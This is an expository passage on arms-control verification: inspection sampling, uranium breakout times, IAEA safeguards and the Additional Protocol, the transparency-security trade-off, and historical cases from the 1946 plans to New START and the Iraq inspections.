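The current glossary lists three common levels of detection probability: 20 per cent (low), 50 per cent (medium) and 90 per cent (high). The table adds 99 per cent for comparison.

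| Detection probability | Cans to check if eight are missing | Cans to check if one is missing |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6 | 40 |
| 50% | 17 | 100 |
| 90% | 51 | 180 |
| 99% | 88 | 198 |

A clever thief would take some plutonium from many cans rather than take whole cans. Removing half the plutonium from each of 16 cans yields the same 8 kg, and inspectors then need to check only 27 cans, but they must be able to tell when a can is half empty. If the thief takes 40 grams from every can, a sample of three is enough, provided that the instruments can detect a shortfall of 4 per cent. The agency therefore combines quick measurements of many items, which find cans that are empty or full of something else, with slower and more precise measurements of a few.

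Sampling saves work only because a thief needs several items. A finished warhead is enough by itself, and so is a vial of a contagious pathogen, because its owner can grow more. For such things, random checks save little, and inspectors have to account for nearly every item. (Proposals to limit AI training face the same question about which amount of computing is too small to matter.)

Inspectors have to check more cans when the stakes are higher. In the earlier example of a state for which successful cheating is worth 1,000 and compliance 100, other parties had to hold the chance of success to 6.25 per cent. Setting *b* to that figure, inspectors would check 59 cans if eight were missing and 188 if one were. Even these samples are large enough only if governments stop every theft that inspectors find.

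Repeated visits help if the violation is slow. Suppose that inspectors visit every month and have an independent 20 per cent chance of noticing a breach each time. If the breach takes a year to give the violator an advantage, the inspectors have a 93 per cent chance of detecting it first, because 0.8<sup>12</sup> is about 0.07. If it takes a month, they have a 20 per cent chance. A modest inspection system can therefore deter a long project while doing little to deter a short one.

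### Breakout time

Breakout time is the time a state needs to go from its permitted position to the forbidden capability. A treaty's inspections must be able to detect a violation within that time. In Nitze's test, breakout time is usually the best estimate of *B*.

For uranium, breakout time depends on what the state already has in stock as well as on its centrifuges. Engineers measure the effort of enrichment in separative work units. To make *P* kg of product from *F* kg of feed, leaving *W* kg of waste, a plant has to do

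*P* × *V*(*x*<sub>P</sub>) + *W* × *V*(*x*<sub>W</sub>) − *F* × *V*(*x*<sub>F</sub>)

units of work, where *x* is the share of uranium-235 in each and *V*(*x*) = (2*x* − 1) ln(*x*/(1 − *x*)). The next table applies this to a plant with a capacity of 5,000 units a year, roughly a thousand good centrifuges. It is making 27.8 kg of uranium at 90 per cent, which contains 25 kg of uranium-235.

| Starting material | Uranium needed | Separative work | Time at full speed |
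|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium (0.7%) | 6.1 tonnes | 5,400 units | 13 months |
| Reactor fuel (3.5%) | 890 kg | 1,500 units | 3.6 months |
| 20% enriched | 146 kg | 290 units | 3 weeks |
| 60% enriched | 49 kg | 62 units | 4 to 5 days |

(The calculation leaves 0.3, 0.7, 3.5 and 20 per cent uranium-235 in the waste respectively.)

The last steps are short because most of the effort goes into removing uranium-238 at the start. By the time uranium is good enough for a power station, the plant has done more than two-thirds of the work towards a bomb. A real breakout would take longer, since engineers might have to reconnect the centrifuges, and would then have to turn the gas into metal and build the weapon. But metalworking and weapon assembly are easier to hide than a large enrichment plant, so inspectors cannot count on detecting them.

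Suppose other governments need two months to confirm a breakout and act on it. If the state has only reactor fuel, inspectors have about seven weeks to raise the alarm, and monthly visits are just enough. If it holds enough uranium at 20 per cent, it can finish the breakout in three weeks, before other governments could act, however often inspectors visit. At plants that declare enrichment of 5 per cent or less, the IAEA can visit the centrifuge halls at short notice, partly to catch a state that is secretly enriching further. Cameras and other instruments can cut the detection time, *D*, almost to zero, but they do not shorten the response time, *R*.

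A state can also cut its breakout time without breaking the NPT, which sets no limit on how far a member may enrich uranium for peaceful purposes. Its neighbours may then face a short deadline even though inspectors have found no violation. To keep *B* long, a treaty may therefore need to restrict stockpiles, enrichment levels and numbers of centrifuges that are harmless in themselves. Better instruments cannot make up for an agreement that allows very short breakout times. The case for these limits is stronger when the forbidden act is irreversible.

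### Iraq's secret enrichment programme

All the methods above start from a list of declared material. A state can cheat by diverting some of that material, or by building a secret plant and feeding it undeclared uranium. It can also combine the two, for instance by taking used fuel from a declared reactor and turning its plutonium into metal at a hidden site. Inspectors could measure all 200 cans in a store and learn nothing about material that was never on the list.

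A high detection rate at declared sites may be misleading. Suppose that inspectors would catch 90 per cent of diversions but only 20 per cent of secret plants. A government that knows this and wants to cheat will build a secret plant. Its chance of being caught is then 20 per cent, and averaging the two rates to 55 per cent would overstate it.

Iraq ratified the NPT in 1969, and IAEA inspectors regularly checked its declared reactor fuel at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and found nothing missing. After Israel bombed a reactor there in 1981, Iraq put large resources into secretly enriching uranium. Its main method used powerful magnets to bend beams of electrically charged uranium, so that the lighter uranium-235 landed in a separate collector. American scientists had used this technique in the Manhattan Project and later abandoned it as inefficient, so foreign intelligence agencies were unlikely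 to look for it. Iraq did some of the research at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings the inspectors did not visit.

Their rules largely explain why. On routine inspections, inspectors could visit only agreed points in declared plants. The agency could also ask for a "special inspection" if it thought a state's information was inadequate, but it needed grounds for suspicion, and it never used this power in Iraq before the war.

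Iraq's secret nuclear programme came to light after its defeat in the Gulf War. In April 1991 the UN Security Council gave inspectors far wider rights than any safeguards agreement had. That June, Iraqi guards fired warning shots while inspectors photographed lorries taking nuclear equipment away, and in July Iraq admitted to the programme. American planners had listed two nuclear targets when the bombing began in January, but inspectors eventually found more than twenty sites.

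Iraq also planned to divert material that the IAEA was monitoring. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, it started a crash project to extract highly enriched uranium from its safeguarded reactor fuel and make a single bomb. Inspectors checked the fuel that November and correctly found it all in place. Iraq intended to use the fuel between inspections, but the war interrupted the work.

### What the Additional Protocol changed

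Discoveries of undeclared activity, such as Iraq's, led the IAEA to start a reform programme in 1993 to check whether states' declarations were complete as well as correct. Some reforms needed no new law, but others required states to grant the agency new rights. The IAEA's board approved a model agreement for these, the Additional Protocol, in 1997. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Additional Protocol* (2021), the protocol is meant to provide assurance about both declared and possible undeclared activities.

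A state that accepts the protocol has to declare its uranium mines, its research on enrichment and reprocessing, the buildings on its nuclear sites, its manufacture of nuclear-related equipment and its exports of specialised items, as well as its stocks of uranium and plutonium. These declarations make a secret programme harder to sustain, because the state's false account has to cover every part of the programme. The state would have to explain a factory making centrifuge parts, for example, even if no uranium ever entered it.

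The protocol also widens inspectors' access. They can ask to see any place on a nuclear site, usually with 24 hours' notice, or two hours or less if they are already there. They can visit other places to resolve a question about a state's declaration. The state may hide commercially or militarily sensitive details, but it must leave inspectors enough access to provide credible assurance that nothing undeclared is going on.

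Once inside a site, inspectors can wipe surfaces with very clean cotton cloths, which laboratories search for uranium or plutonium particles about a thousandth of a millimetre across. By measuring the isotopes in a single uranium particle, analysts can tell how highly enriched it is. A particle enriched to 60 per cent in a plant that declares 5 per cent needs an explanation, even if the material it came from left long ago. Particles carried in from elsewhere could lead to a false accusation, so inspectors first test their own hands and clothes. The IAEA already had the right to take these environmental samples at places it could inspect under existing agreements, and the Additional Protocol extended this right to many more places.

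Inspectors from the IAEA have no right to search a country at random. Under the Additional Protocol, they may not check a state's declarations mechanically or systematically, and they need a question or an inconsistency to justify a visit to most places outside nuclear sites. Sampling air, water and soil over a wide area could help them find a plant that nobody suspects, but the agency's board has to approve the method first. Computer models and tests of ordinary explosives for a warhead involve no nuclear material, so swipe samples may not detect them. The IAEA accepts that it cannot give absolute assurance that a state has no undeclared nuclear activities.

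The IAEA's strongest verdict, the "broader conclusion", is that all nuclear material in a country remains in peaceful activities. The agency reaches it after finding no sign of diversion or undeclared nuclear work. How much reassurance this gives depends on how likely the agency was to find such signs if they existed. The sampling formula gives this probability for a store of cans, but nobody can calculate it for a whole country. The conclusion also covers only the past year, so it doesn't guarantee future compliance.

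For 2025 the agency drew the broader conclusion for 75 states, according to an EU (2026) statement to its board. The agency was still evaluating 63 others with both a comprehensive agreement and the protocol. It could not reach any conclusion about some of the nuclear material Iran had declared. War can also interrupt verification. The agency could not draw the broader conclusion for Ukraine because conditions outside Ukraine's control kept inspectors from some of its declared material.

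According to the IAEA, the Additional Protocol was in force in 144 states on 30 June 2025, and 138 of them also had comprehensive safeguards agreements. Guinea and Somalia brought both agreements into force in 2026, bringing the number of states with both to about 140. States without both include Brazil and Argentina, which have substantial nuclear industries. At the end of 2024, the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA* listed 47 states that had a comprehensive agreement but no protocol.

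States that have not signed the IAEA's Additional Protocol are breaking no rule, because signing is voluntary. Hiroshima for Peace reports that Brazil opposes making it the standard for safeguards. South Africa, whose protocol dates from 2002, wants every state to adopt it but accepts that none has to. A government planning a secret bomb has a reason to stay out, but staying out is weak evidence of such a plan, because a government with nothing to hide may also dislike giving foreign inspectors more access.

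## Why rivals resist inspection

A state that is complying with an arms agreement may still resist inspection, because inspection that proves compliance may also reveal secrets that weaken the state. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) calls this the transparency-security trade-off and argues that it is the main reason states seldom limit their weapons. Arming is expensive, and two rivals could in principle agree on whatever settlement an arms race would lead to and save the money. Fear of secret cheating, the usual explanation for their failure to do so, doesn't explain why states refuse the inspections that can remove that fear.

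### A deal without inspectors

In their model, two states bargain over repeated rounds to divide something they both want, such as territory or influence. One of them, the builder, may try to arm in secret. The other, the monitor, can offer the builder a share each round or turn to a costly response, such as war, sanctions or an arms race. An attempt to arm costs the builder *k* and succeeds in that round with probability *λ*. Success becomes known at once, and the monitor then has to offer more. The monitor detects a failed attempt with probability *τ*<sub>c</sub> if the builder is closed to inspectors and the monitor must rely on spies and satellites, and with a higher probability *τ*<sub>o</sub> if the builder opens up.

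Suppose the builder stays closed and promises not to arm, and the monitor offers it a better share in return. This deal can hold if and only if

*δ*[*λ* + *τ*<sub>c</sub>(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ *δλ*(*W* − *V*) − *k*.

The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat. *W* is what the builder can expect once it is armed, and *V* is what it gets if the monitor punishes it. The builder gains *W* − *V* only if the attempt succeeds (*λ*), and the discount factor *δ* shrinks that gain slightly because it arrives a round later. The builder also has to pay *k*. On the left, *S* is the surplus, which is everything the two sides save by avoiding arming and conflict. It is the most the monitor can pay for good behaviour before the monitor would rather break the deal. The builder loses this reward if the weapon works and everyone learns of it, or if the attempt fails and the monitor notices.

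Suppose everything in dispute, now and in future, is worth 100. A conflict today would give the builder 30 and the monitor 65, and destroy the remaining 5. An armed builder could expect 60. With *k* at 0.1 and *δ* at 0.99, the required chance of detection depends heavily on how fast the builder can arm.

| Chance that one round of secret arming succeeds | Chance of detection needed per round |
|---|---|
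| 2% | 8% |
| 5% | 24% |
| 10% | 53% |
| 15% | 86% |
| 20% | No level is high enough |

In the last row, the weapon too often arrives before the monitor can act, so even perfect detection cannot support a deal. Coe and Vaynman exclude such cases by assuming that rounds are short and *λ* is small. Under these assumptions, they find that two states could always make a deal, however tempting the weapon, if inspections revealed nothing except compliance. This result may fail for a technology that a state can acquire in one quick step, because the response could come too late, as it would if breakout took three weeks and the response took two months.

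### When no level of openness works

Inspectors raise the chance of detection, but they may also learn where the builder's air defences are weak or how few shells it has. Let *M* be what the monitor could expect from a conflict started after its inspectors had looked around. An open deal has to deter secret cheating, as before, and also meet a further condition:

1 + *δM* + *δ*[*λW* + (1 − *λ*)*V*] − *k* ≤ 1/(1 − *δ*).

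The right-hand side is the total value in dispute, 100 in the example. The left-hand side adds what the monitor could get by exploiting its new knowledge to what the builder could get by expelling the inspectors and arming openly (the 1 is the value of the current round). If the left-hand side is larger, no division of the total can satisfy both states.

When arming succeeds 10 per cent of the time, as in one row of the table, the condition fails once *M* rises above about 67. Suppose that spies alone would detect 20 per cent of attempts, and that inspections would raise this to 60 per cent. The deal holds if inspections also raise *M*, the monitor's prospects in a conflict, from 65 to 66, but not if they raise it to 69. In the second case, the two states could scale the inspections back until *M* is 67, but if the risk grows in step with detection, they would then catch only about 40 per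 cent of attempts, too few to deter cheating. No level of inspection would be both revealing enough for the monitor and safe enough for the inspected state.

The trade-off between detecting cheating and protecting secrets is worst when a weapon is small, quick to make or easy to pass off as civilian, because inspectors then have to look in more places. It also gets worse when the weapon is kept near other secrets. A ban on producing bomb material requires visits to a few large plants, while a ban on turning the material into bombs could require visits to many military bases. Coe and Vaynman use this difference to explain why the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran provided for close monitoring of its enrichment plants but not of its military bases. Inspection harms an open society less because foreigners can already learn much about it from newspapers.

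### Saddam's palaces and Britain's bare cupboard

After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors dismantled Iraq's secret weapons programmes. Iraq had suspended what was left of them by 1996, although it planned to restart them once sanctions ended. But it kept obstructing the inspectors, and in 2003 the United States invaded, largely to end programmes that no longer existed.

Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by the political scientist Gregory Koblentz, argue that Saddam Hussein blocked inspections to protect himself. Washington was helping his domestic opponents try to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. To confirm that Iraq had disarmed, inspectors needed to see Saddam's palaces, which were big enough to hide a laboratory but were also where he slept. They also needed to question the Special Security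 Office, which had concealed the weapons programmes and ran his bodyguard. Almost every visit that Iraq blocked involved sites like these. In captured recordings of Saddam's meetings, officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

American officials mostly took the obstruction as a sign of guilt. They had some reason to, since Iraq had hidden most of its biological programme from outsiders until Saddam's son-in-law defected, years after the war. But by 2002 the American finding that Iraq was still seeking such weapons rested almost entirely on presumption. Coe and Vaynman conclude that without the trade-off, Iraq would have let the inspectors in and there would have been no war. The evidence for Saddam's fear is strong, but it is less certain that disarming would have satisfied an American government that was also trying to remove him.

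Between the world wars, the great powers limited their navies but not their armies or air forces. The Washington and London treaties of 1922 and 1930 capped the size, total tonnage and guns of large warships without any inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty was confident that it would soon hear of one. Aircraft and soldiers were harder to monitor without inspectors, because a factory making airliners could switch to bombers and a country with conscription could expand its army quickly. Inspectors could probably have monitored them, since Allied supervisors had checked Germany's disarmament after 1919, and even the French, who were inclined to be strict, agreed that this had worked.

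France wanted inspections in any new treaty on land or air forces, but Britain refused because its stocks of war material were dangerously low. The First Lord of the Admiralty feared that inspectors would expose the "bareness of the cupboard". Britain had promised to defend France against a German attack, and ministers thought the French would stop believing the promise if they saw the shortages. Britain was hiding its weakness from France as much as from an enemy. The model includes only two rivals, so it does not quite capture this motive.

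Coe and Vaynman add that the powers could have banned all motor vehicles, including civilian ones. Spies could have verified such a ban, but the powers would have had to give up a large part of their civilian economies.

### Three inspections or seven

The clearest dispute over the number of inspections came in the talks on banning nuclear tests. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) reports that in 1958 experts from both blocs concluded that 170 control posts could detect 90 per cent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. Small explosions were hard to tell from earthquakes, so Washington wanted inspectors to visit some of the suspicious sites and at first asked for about 20 visits a year. The Soviet Union offered three in 1960. In November 1961 it withdrew the offer, saying that the West only wanted to send in "NATO spies", according to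 TIME's *world test ban chronology*. A year later it was again willing to consider two or three.

The United States based the number of yearly inspections it wanted on a rule of one for every five unidentified tremors. The chief American negotiator, Dean (1963), explained in *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25* that Soviet scientists expected no more than 60 such tremors a year, which meant 12 inspections, while American scientists expected up to 100, which meant 20. Late in 1962 Dean told the Soviet deputy foreign minister that better instruments might reduce the number of inspections to between eight and ten. The Soviet government understood him to have offered between two and four. Kennedy (1963) wrote in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* that "there appears to have been some misunderstanding," and he offered precautions to stop inspectors from spying on their way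 to a site.

By April 1963 the United States and Britain wanted seven on-site inspections a year, and the Soviet Union would accept three. Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, told Khrushchev in a joint letter that the gap "should not be impossible to resolve" (State Department, *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in the Soviet Union*, 1963). They suggested spreading the quota over several years so that either side could use it more flexibly.

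Even if inspectors chose the most suspicious tremors, neither three nor seven visits a year offered much protection against a single secret test. Seven would have been noticeably better against a series of tests, which a state usually needs to develop a new weapon. Suppose there were 60 suspicious tremors a year and inspectors chose among them at random, though in practice they would choose more carefully and do better. If one was a secret test, three visits would find it 5 per cent of the time and seven visits 12 per cent. If five were secret tests, the chance of finding at least one would be 23 per cent with three visits and 47 per cent with seven.

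The Soviets had reason to fear espionage. President Eisenhower saw inspections partly as a way to open Soviet society to outside observers. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position", according to Burr and Montford. The British had made much the same complaint in the 1930s.

The Partial Test Ban Treaty of August 1963 covered only the tests that each side could detect from a distance. It left out underground tests, the only kind for which the United States insisted on inspectors, and both the United States and the Soviet Union kept testing underground for decades.

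### Counting missiles from space

In 1964 the United States proposed freezing both sides' numbers of missiles and bombers, with inspectors to check. The Soviet Union refused. American officials privately disliked the idea too, since inspections might have revealed details of their own warheads. Coe and Vaynman report in the online appendix to their article that Washington sometimes proposed inspections it would not have accepted itself, because it expected Moscow to say no.

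Eight years later the two countries signed SALT I, the first agreement to limit their long-range missiles. It contained no inspections. By then each country had good photographic satellites, which could count silos and submarines but not the missiles inside them, so the negotiators limited silos and submarines instead of missiles. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide its launchers from them. Because nobody was counting warheads, both sides could and did keep fitting several to each missile.

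Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites for SALT I. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, think a change in the rockets mattered too. In 1962 American intelligence found that the Soviet space and missile programmes used the same boosters and launch sites, so a photograph of a rocket did not show what it was for. By the early 1970s the military kept its missiles in hardened silos, while space rockets had become larger and flew from well-known launch centres. Satellites could photograph the silos, but the limits were practical only because a silo no longer looked like anything civilian.

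New START, signed in 2010, limited warheads as well as missiles, so verifying it required on-site inspections. Inspectors could pick a missile at a base and count its warheads, which the host could cover so that only their number showed. Both sides accepted these inspections for years, but the visits stopped during the pandemic, and in August 2022 Russia refused to let them resume. That December, Ukrainian drones reached Russian bomber bases. When President Putin suspended the treaty two months later, he accused the West of helping Ukraine attack those bases while asking to inspect them. Whatever his other motives, the complaint fits the model, in which inspections become more valuable to an attacker as conflict becomes more likely.

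The treaty expired three years later with no successor. According to Arms Control Today's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), President Trump rejected Putin's offer to keep observing the treaty's limits while the two countries negotiated, and his secretary of state called for a "new era" of arms control that would include China.

The nuclear part of the Shenzhen statement of November 2026 is two sentences long in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). The three presidents promised a dialogue and reaffirmed that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. They set no limits, no timetable and no means of verification. According to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), Putin said that the declaration would not force any country to comply.

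The Arms Control Association noticed a possible change in China's position, because President Xi's statement did not repeat the usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before China will negotiate. But Trump said the same day that China wanted the United States to give up 2,000 weapons in return for China stopping its build-up, which he called hard to do.

### Weapons that look like civilian goods

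Vaynman and Volpe extend the idea of a trade-off from particular treaties to whole technologies. Almost every technology has both military and civilian uses, so they ask what makes some harder to control than others, and identify two qualities.

Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use. It depends on what the technology looks like, how people develop it, where they deploy it and how fast they can convert it. When the two uses are hard to tell apart, monitors need much more access to detect cheating.

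Integration is how widely a technology is used across the armed forces and the economy, which depends partly on how cheap the technology is. When integration is high, inspectors checking one thing will also see many others. An inspection to confirm that a drone factory makes no armed drones could also reveal how many unarmed military drones the country can make and the trade secrets of its commercial drones.

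Vaynman and Volpe rated 24 weapons technologies on both qualities. Some of these changed over time, which gave 29 cases in all.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell from civilian goods** | Long-range missiles after 1970: limits that satellites could check | Warships, aircraft, artillery: limits checked by intelligence or by restricted inspections |
| **Hard to tell from civilian goods** | Nuclear fuel technology: a treaty with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones, satellites after 1970: almost no agreements |

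A uranium enrichment plant that makes reactor fuel can also make bomb material, so inspectors have to go inside. Most governments accept this because the visits reveal little about their tanks or aircraft. In 1967 West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use IAEA inspectors for industrial espionage. But they also saw that inspections would let the Soviets confirm that West Germany was not building a bomb, which would give the Soviets less reason to attack.

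Vaynman and Volpe use the term "dead zone" for technologies whose military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart and that are so widely integrated into both sectors that inspections could expose other secrets. Anti-satellite weapons are one example. American and Soviet negotiators tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to ban them, and failed each time. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also disable it. Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to put the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons, and the Americans, who considered it a civilian vehicle, could not find a way to prove that it was harmless. Letting Soviet inspectors examine American spacecraft would have exposed secrets that Washington would not risk. The one treaty in the dead zone, the Biological Weapons Convention, has no inspection system.

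The pattern is persuasive, though Vaynman and Volpe assigned the ratings themselves, and only five cases are in the dead zone. Rivals also had other reasons to disagree about satellites in the 1980s. The two scholars accept that politics matters and claim only that technology has a separate effect.

They expect AI to end up in the dead zone as well, because military and civilian systems will look alike and both will be widespread. For such technologies they suggest limiting what states do instead of what they own, so that other governments could watch for the effects of an attack without inspections. They concede that governments could respond to a violation only after the damage was done, which may be tolerable for many cyber attacks but not where the damage from first use is irreversible.

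### Proving compliance without revealing secrets

States can also try to change the trade-off. They could hand inspections to a neutral body that reports only whether a state is complying, but the CIA's penetration of the inspection teams in Iraq shows why a suspicious government might not trust such a body. Or they could use instruments that measure only what is needed to check compliance. For the INF Treaty, American engineers built an X-ray sensor that could tell a banned Soviet missile from a similar-looking permitted one while revealing little else about the missile.

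Warheads are harder to verify because the object being inspected is itself secret. If two countries agree to dismantle warheads, each will want to know that the other is not handing over dummies, but neither can let foreigners look inside. In 2014 the physicists Alexander Glaser and Robert Goldston and the computer scientist Boaz Barak proposed a solution in *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification*. They borrowed the idea from cryptography, where a zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

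The inspector first needs a warhead that is certainly real, such as one picked at random from a missile on active duty, and then compares every other warhead with this template. A beam of neutrons passes through each warhead, and detectors behind it count how many get through at each point. Those counts would reveal the design, so the host secretly preloads each detector with exactly the number of counts that would bring a real warhead's total to an agreed figure.

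Suppose every detector should read 1,000 neutrons if the warhead is real, and a real warhead lets 300 through at some point. The host loads the detector there with 700 beforehand, so the inspector reads 1,000, as at every other point, and the image is blank. If the object is a dummy that lets 450 through, the detector reads 1,150 and the inspector knows that something is wrong. The random scatter in the readings also reveals nothing about the warhead, because it is the same as if all 1,000 counts had come from the beam.

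The host could try to cheat by loading the detectors to suit the dummy. It therefore has to prepare two supposedly identical sets, and the inspector randomly chooses which goes behind the template and which behind the object under test. A host that doctors one set has a 50 per cent chance of being caught in each round, and about a 3 per cent chance of escaping detection over five rounds.

The 2014 proposal relied on computer simulations. Two years later Sébastien Philippe, working with Glaser, Goldston and Francesco d'Errico, tested the method with real neutrons on patterns of small aluminium and steel cubes, and it distinguished matching patterns from different ones. A group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology instead used high-energy photons that particular isotopes absorb and re-emit at characteristic energies. Like Philippe's, the experiment it reported in 2018 used no real warhead,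 but it distinguished mock warheads containing depleted uranium from fakes in which lead replaced the uranium.

In the model's terms, such methods are meant to raise *τ*<sub>o</sub> without changing *M*, but they do so only for objects that the host presents for inspection. A government that keeps a hundred undeclared warheads in a tunnel can pass every test, and finding the tunnel still requires the kind of access governments refuse.

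### Is secrecy the real obstacle?

Nancy Gallagher's *The Politics of Verification* (1999) explains the long test-ban dispute differently. She argues that no technical standard can show how much verification is "adequate", and that people's answers depend on how they see the adversary, what they want from a treaty, and how they weigh the risk of cheating against the risk of having no treaty. An argument about the number of inspections may therefore be an argument about whether to cooperate at all.

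The record supports much of her argument. The United States cut its demand from 20 inspections to seven in a few years. Better instruments explain part of the cut, but Kennedy was willing to consider six or even five if the other arrangements were right. His defence secretary, Robert McNamara, thought an imperfect ban was safer than none. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to go on testing, so more inspections would not have won them over. They accepted the 1963 treaty, which had no inspections, once the White House agreed to their conditions on further testing and better monitoring.

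Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic politics causes so much trouble only because the trade-off between transparency and security is severe. If inspections posed no security risk, a president could demand as many as the most suspicious senator wanted, and Moscow could accept them. This argument holds for opponents who are honestly worried about cheating, but not for those who want the weapons.

Other sceptics blame adversaries' aims. In *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, Trachtenberg (2025), a former Pentagon official, argues that Americans wrongly assume that Russia and China value stability as they do. He thinks both countries are building up their forces to overturn the existing order. Washington hoped that the ABM Treaty would persuade the Soviet Union to restrain its offensive missiles, but the largest Soviet build-up followed it. He also quotes the strategist Colin Gray's remark that arms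 control works best when it is needed least.

This argument addresses a gap in Coe and Vaynman's model, which assumes that both sides would like to avoid the cost of arming. A government that expects to win the race, or that needs the weapons for a war it intends to fight, may see little to gain from a deal. Yet hostile states have made deals. The Soviet Union hardly accepted the American idea of world order in 1972, but it still limited its silos, which satellites could count.

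The absence of limits in 2026 helps test whether fear of inspection is what stops rivals from agreeing to them, because the trade-off is mild for silos. The European Council on Foreign Relations cites the arms-control scholar Jeffrey Lewis, who thinks China would probably stay below New START's limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers even if it loaded every launcher it has. Satellites could check much of such a limit, although mobile missiles would be harder to count and checking warheads would still require inspectors. The United States, Russia and China could therefore accept a rough cap without opening a single base, but none of them has. Fear of inspection cannot explain this, and the better explanations are political. China thinks the larger arsenals should shrink first, and the United States let the last treaty lapse while it waited for China.

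## What non-proliferation treaties have achieved

The first talks on controlling nuclear weapons, in 1946, also failed for political reasons within the year. The United States then had a handful of bombs, no other country had any, and American officials were seriously discussing whether to give theirs up. The NPT followed two decades later and has lasted far longer, but its main obligations fall on states that never had nuclear weapons.

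### The plans of 1946

In January 1946 the State Department set up a committee to work out how to control atomic energy internationally. Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, chaired it with David Lilienthal. Most of the ideas came from their consultants, above all the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. The consultants thought that inspection alone would fail. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, they worried that people who did no nuclear research of their own would not know enough to recognise new threats. A government with an enrichment plant could also claim to be making reactor fuel, and inspectors would have to guess whether that was true.

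Their report therefore proposed that an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations own the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could contribute to a bomb, while states kept their power stations under licence. Any national enrichment plant would break the agreement, so inspectors would not need to establish its purpose. A government that wanted to use the authority's plants for weapons would first have to seize them, which everyone would notice. The consultants wanted this warning to come early enough for other states to respond, which is the same test as *D* + *R* ≤ *B*. The authority would also spread its plants among several countries, so that no state would be far ahead if the system collapsed (Zaidi and Dafoe, *International Control of Powerful Technology*, 2021).

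A seizure gives useful warning only if the plant holds nothing a state can quickly turn into a bomb. The consultants hoped to ensure this by "denaturing" nuclear fuel, or mixing in another isotope so that the fuel would still run a reactor but not readily explode. Other scientists soon criticised the idea, and it never worked as the consultants had hoped. Without it, a government that seized a store of plutonium might have needed only weeks to make a weapon. The report also left open whether the United States would destroy its existing bombs or hand them to the United Nations.

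President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American proposal. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the earlier report and made it tougher. His version returned mining and refining to private companies and demanded swift punishment for violators, possibly including atomic attack, with no Security Council veto. He also wanted a survey of Soviet uranium resources before the United States gave up anything. Henry Wallace, the commerce secretary, objected that the Soviet Union's only two cards were its secret uranium deposits and secret scientific progress, and that Washington wanted to see both before deciding whether to continue the game.

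A few days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed almost the reverse. States would first ban and destroy atomic weapons, then work out the supervision.

| | Acheson-Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who does the dangerous work** | An international authority, from the mines onwards | An international authority, with private firms mining and refining | Individual states |
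| **When the United States gives up its bombs** | In stages, with the bombs' final use left open | In the later stages, after a survey of Soviet resources | Within three months of the treaty taking effect |
| **What happens to a violator** | A seizure warns other states, which can then respond | Immediate punishment, with no veto | Its own courts punish the offenders, and the Security Council veto remains |

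The negotiators could not find an order of steps that was safe for both sides. Gromyko's plan would have had the Americans destroy their bombs without good evidence that the Soviet Union was not building any. Baruch's would have had the Soviet Union reveal its uranium to an armed rival that could then abandon the agreement. The public argument was mostly about the veto, which mattered less. Wallace pointed out that if a state broke the treaty, the others would be free to act, even to go to war, whatever the Security Council did.

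Neither government wanted a deal enough to take these risks. Many American officials thought they needed the bomb to protect Western Europe from the much larger Soviet army, and expected the United States to be the only country with it for many years. Few knew how small the American stockpile was. One war plan from January 1946 assumed 196 bombs when there were about seven. After Hiroshima, Stalin had committed to building a Soviet bomb, and he opposed letting foreign inspectors into the country. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up the project. In December 1946 ten members of the UN commission voted for the American plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which ended the plan's chances. The first Soviet test, in August 1949, surprised most American intelligence officers.

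Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that there were more than enough reasons for the talks to fail, and that better-informed policymaking would probably not have saved them. They think an agreement would have required a much bigger change, such as Stalin's death in 1945 or rough equality between the two countries in nuclear and conventional forces. They also warn that this is a single case, and that historians know much less about Soviet decisions than about American ones. But the difficulty over the order of steps arises whenever one side has a decisive weapon and the other is still trying to build it, so it did not depend on Stalin's character.

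### The NPT bargain

By the end of 1964 Britain, France and China had also tested nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union then pursued the more modest aim of preventing more countries from acquiring them. The NPT opened for signature in 1968, took effect in 1970 and now has 191 parties. It recognises as nuclear-weapon states the five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967. The other members promise never to acquire one and accept IAEA inspections of their nuclear material. In return they may share in peaceful nuclear technology, and Article VI commits all parties, including the five, to negotiate in good faith on disarmament.

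Members without the bomb also benefit from each other's restraint. A government that wants the bomb only because its neighbour might build one can go without if it believes the neighbour will also go without. Inspections help to justify that belief. For such a government, the treaty turns a possible race into the stag hunt described earlier.

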